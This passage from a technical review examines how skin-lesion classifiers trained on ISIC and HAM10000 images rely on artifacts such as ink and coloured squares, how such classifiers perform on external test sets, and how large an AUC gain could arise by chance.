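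The algorithms seem to have done better on images from the new countries than on those from Barcelona, even though Barcelona was the familiar source. On a subset labelled "external", which appears to contain the new countries' images, the top 25 algorithms recognised an average of 75% of melanomas and 92% of nevi, compared with 70% and 74% for Barcelona.

The top 25 algorithms may have used the source of an image as a shortcut. In one part of HAM10000, labelled with the name of an imaging device, they recognised 99% of the nevi but called every melanoma a nevus. Combalia and colleagues think such differences probably reflect the mix of melanomas and nevi in each source. This is weak evidence, though, because all 25 algorithms would be unlikely to miss every melanoma unless there were very few of them.

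The analysis also compared images with and without pen marks. These are the average shares of correct diagnoses among the top 25 algorithms:

| Diagnosis | Without ink | With ink |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 71% | 53% |
| Nevus | 82% | 76% |
| Benign keratosis | 57% | 41% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 84% | 75% |
| Actinic keratosis | 53% | 50% |

Ink is more common beside carcinomas and actinic keratoses, but the errors only partly fit the idea that the algorithms mistook inked melanomas for these lesions. The algorithms called 9.8% of inked melanomas basal cell carcinomas, up from 3.3% without ink, but the share they called actinic keratoses stayed at about 4%. More than half of the extra errors were melanomas called nevi, which rose from 13% to 23%. An algorithm that had simply learned to associate ink with cancer would instead have mistaken inked nevi for cancer.

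In the Heidelberg pairs, which show the same lesions with and without ink, the ink caused false alarms instead of missed melanomas. The effect of ink may well depend on the classifier and its training data.

Unusual lesions caused even more errors than ink. The algorithms recognised 71% of pigmented melanomas but 46% of unpigmented ones, and 83% of pigmented nevi but 35% of unpigmented ones. They also classified 47% of the images of unfamiliar diseases as malignant. Removing every artifact would not fix these errors, so it might not improve scores on images from other clinics very much.

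### Weak shortcuts on unfamiliar images

In their 2023 experiments with coloured squares, Bissoto and colleagues separated two changes that usually occur together at a new clinic. In a correlation shift, a familiar cue is linked differently to the diagnosis. In a diversity shift, the images contain patterns that were absent from training, such as those produced by another camera. The researchers trained networks on 6,128 HAM10000 images with squares, then pasted squares into 8,201 Barcelona images and 839 clinical Atlas images. This let them change the link between square and diagnosis while keeping the unfamiliar images the same.

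Even the weakest link between the square and the diagnosis, a 52% match, affected the networks. As the link grew stronger, performance changed linearly on a log-odds scale, with no threshold below which the networks ignored the square. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained the networks with group DRO.

One experiment on everyday photographs tested whether a network relies more on a shortcut when images are unfamiliar, meaning that they show new kinds of object within the same broad class. It compared slopes, or how steeply performance changed as the shortcut became more strongly linked to the label in training.

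| Squares in the test images | Slope, familiar objects | Slope, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours, same link | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Same colours, different link | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| No squares | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| New colours | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Unfamiliar objects weakened the effect of the square by 10% to 16%, although Bissoto and colleagues had expected them to strengthen it. Most of the reliance remained as long as the familiar square was in the image.

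An external score is therefore weak evidence about a remedy if the new clinic's images contain none of the training set's artifacts. Researchers could learn more by pasting those artifacts into the external images and measuring how the predictions change. This would test whether the classifier relies on them in images from a new camera, even if the artifacts don't occur there naturally.

### How much of a gain could be chance

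Many external sets are too small to measure the gains that researchers report. Each half of MClass has 20 malignant and 80 benign images. A formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error of an AUC, A, from the number of malignant images, m, and benign images, b:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (b − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × b)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates the chance that two random malignant images both score higher than a random benign one. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates the chance that a random malignant image scores higher than two random benign ones.

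For an AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739 and Q₂ is 0.781. The three terms in the brackets are 0.128, 0.316 and 4.628, which add up to 5.07. Dividing by 1,600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.056. The 95% interval extends about 0.11 either way, from 0.74 to 0.96.

Adding benign images would barely reduce the standard error. Even an unlimited number would lower it only to 0.054, because 20 melanomas are too few to represent melanomas in general.

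Comparing two models on the same images reduces the error in the estimated difference between them, because both models score higher on a set with unusually easy lesions. If each model's AUC estimate has a standard error of 0.056 and the two estimates have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is 0.056 × √(2(1 − r)).

| Correlation between the two AUC estimates | 95% margin for the difference |
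|---|---|
| 0 (separate sets of images) | ±0.16 |
| 0.5 | ±0.11 |
| 0.8 | ±0.07 |
| 0.9 | ±0.05 |

The correlation depends on how similarly the two models score individual lesions, so published AUCs aren't enough to calculate it. DeLong's test, which Marchetti and colleagues used, works from the individual scores.

A gain of 0.03 on MClass is within the margin even at a correlation of 0.9. The largest external gain from unlearning, 0.138 on the clinical half of MClass, would exceed the margin at a correlation of 0.5, but it was the best of 45 comparisons, and the best of many tends to be partly luck. A test would need roughly 250 melanomas and 1,000 benign lesions to reduce the margin to ±0.02 at a correlation of 0.8. These margins cover only the choice of lesions, and retraining the same network adds further variation.

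### Large pretrained models

Models pretrained on very large image collections might depend less on the habits of any one clinic. *Multimodal, Multi-Disease Medical Imaging Foundation Model (MerMED-FM)* (2025) reports promising AUCs on the smartphone pictures of PAD-UFES-20, with 0.930 for its own model and 0.947 for PanDerm, a dermatology model pretrained on millions of images. But the researchers fine-tuned the models on datasets within their respective domains, so it is unclear whether these scores come from an external test, and comparing them with those of networks trained only on ISIC images would be unfair.

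Audits of these models often focus more on patient groups than on image artifacts. *DermINO* (2025) reports that another large dermatology model performs consistently across skin types and between the sexes, but this provides little evidence about how rulers or ink affect its predictions.

Some pretrained models also rely on artifacts. Pen marks raised the predicted probability of malignancy in general-purpose multimodal models, and a red tint made a classifier built on a skin-lesion version of CLIP miss more melanomas. The filter that *S²COPE* used to clean the training data caught only 83.4% of the images with artifacts, which may partly explain why pasted patches still misled the retrained classifier. These experiments used ISIC images or generated skin, so they don't show how much this reliance matters at another hospital.

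### Hospital images and prospective tests

Recent work on remedies still relies heavily on ISIC. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) and the 2026 weight-editing experiment by Yang and colleagues both used ISIC's coloured patches as their skin lesion test. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues tested a remedy on hospital images by cropping dark frames from the Barcelona pictures. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points in all six of their networks. However, the training images came from the same hospital, and the standard deviation between data splits was 1 to 5 points.

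External tests are also rare in related work. Of 15 studies in *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy*, a review and meta-analysis, only one had an external validation set, of 200 patients or images.

In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on HAM10000 and the Interactive Atlas, then tested it on PAD-UFES-20 without adapting it. Its average F1 across four diagnoses fell from 74.3% to 54.9%, while AUC held up better. The classifier could still rank lesions fairly well, but its decisions and predicted probabilities were less reliable. The researchers did not apply any method to reduce its reliance on artifacts.

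In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial unlearning of sex and age rather than artifacts. They compared it with ordinary training and with a network that learned to predict sex or age alongside the diagnosis. When the training set was balanced or mostly female, both unlearning sex and learning to predict it narrowed or closed the gap between male and female patients. Because these opposite treatments had similar effects, the benefit may come from training on a second task rather than from removing information. The same doubt applies to unlearning ink, rulers and cameras. Performance and the pattern of bias both changed noticeably on two external datasets.

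The strongest evidence would come from a prospective study, which fixes the classifier before testing it on new patients as they arrive. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) found 11 eligible prospective studies published up to July 2025, five of which gave results for AI alone. Its summary does not describe any of the AI systems as trained or modified to ignore artifacts. Two searches of arXiv and one of PubMed for work from 2025 and 2026 also found no prospective test of a classifier with such a remedy. Those searches did not cover news reports or manufacturers' unpublished tests.

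Clinics can also keep some artifacts away from the classifier. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, describe DERM, a commercial system used at two British hospitals. Staff did not submit lesions obscured by hair, tattoos or scars to DERM, and instead referred those patients for a dermatologist's review. The second version of DERM caught all 18 melanomas at the smaller hospital, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity was 82.4% to 100%.

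The contest winner in the New York study combined 18 models, four of which took the image's size as an input, along with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's site. By contrast, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had used image size as a label for the camera so that their networks would unlearn it.

Marchetti and colleagues have made their study images public, so other researchers could run a treated and an untreated network on the same 603 lesions, as long as neither network was trained on them. With 95 melanomas and a correlation of 0.8 between the two AUC estimates, the margin of error for the difference in AUC would be about ±0.03, small enough to detect a moderate gain. Pasting rulers or ink into the same images would show whether reduced reliance on artifacts contributed to the gain.
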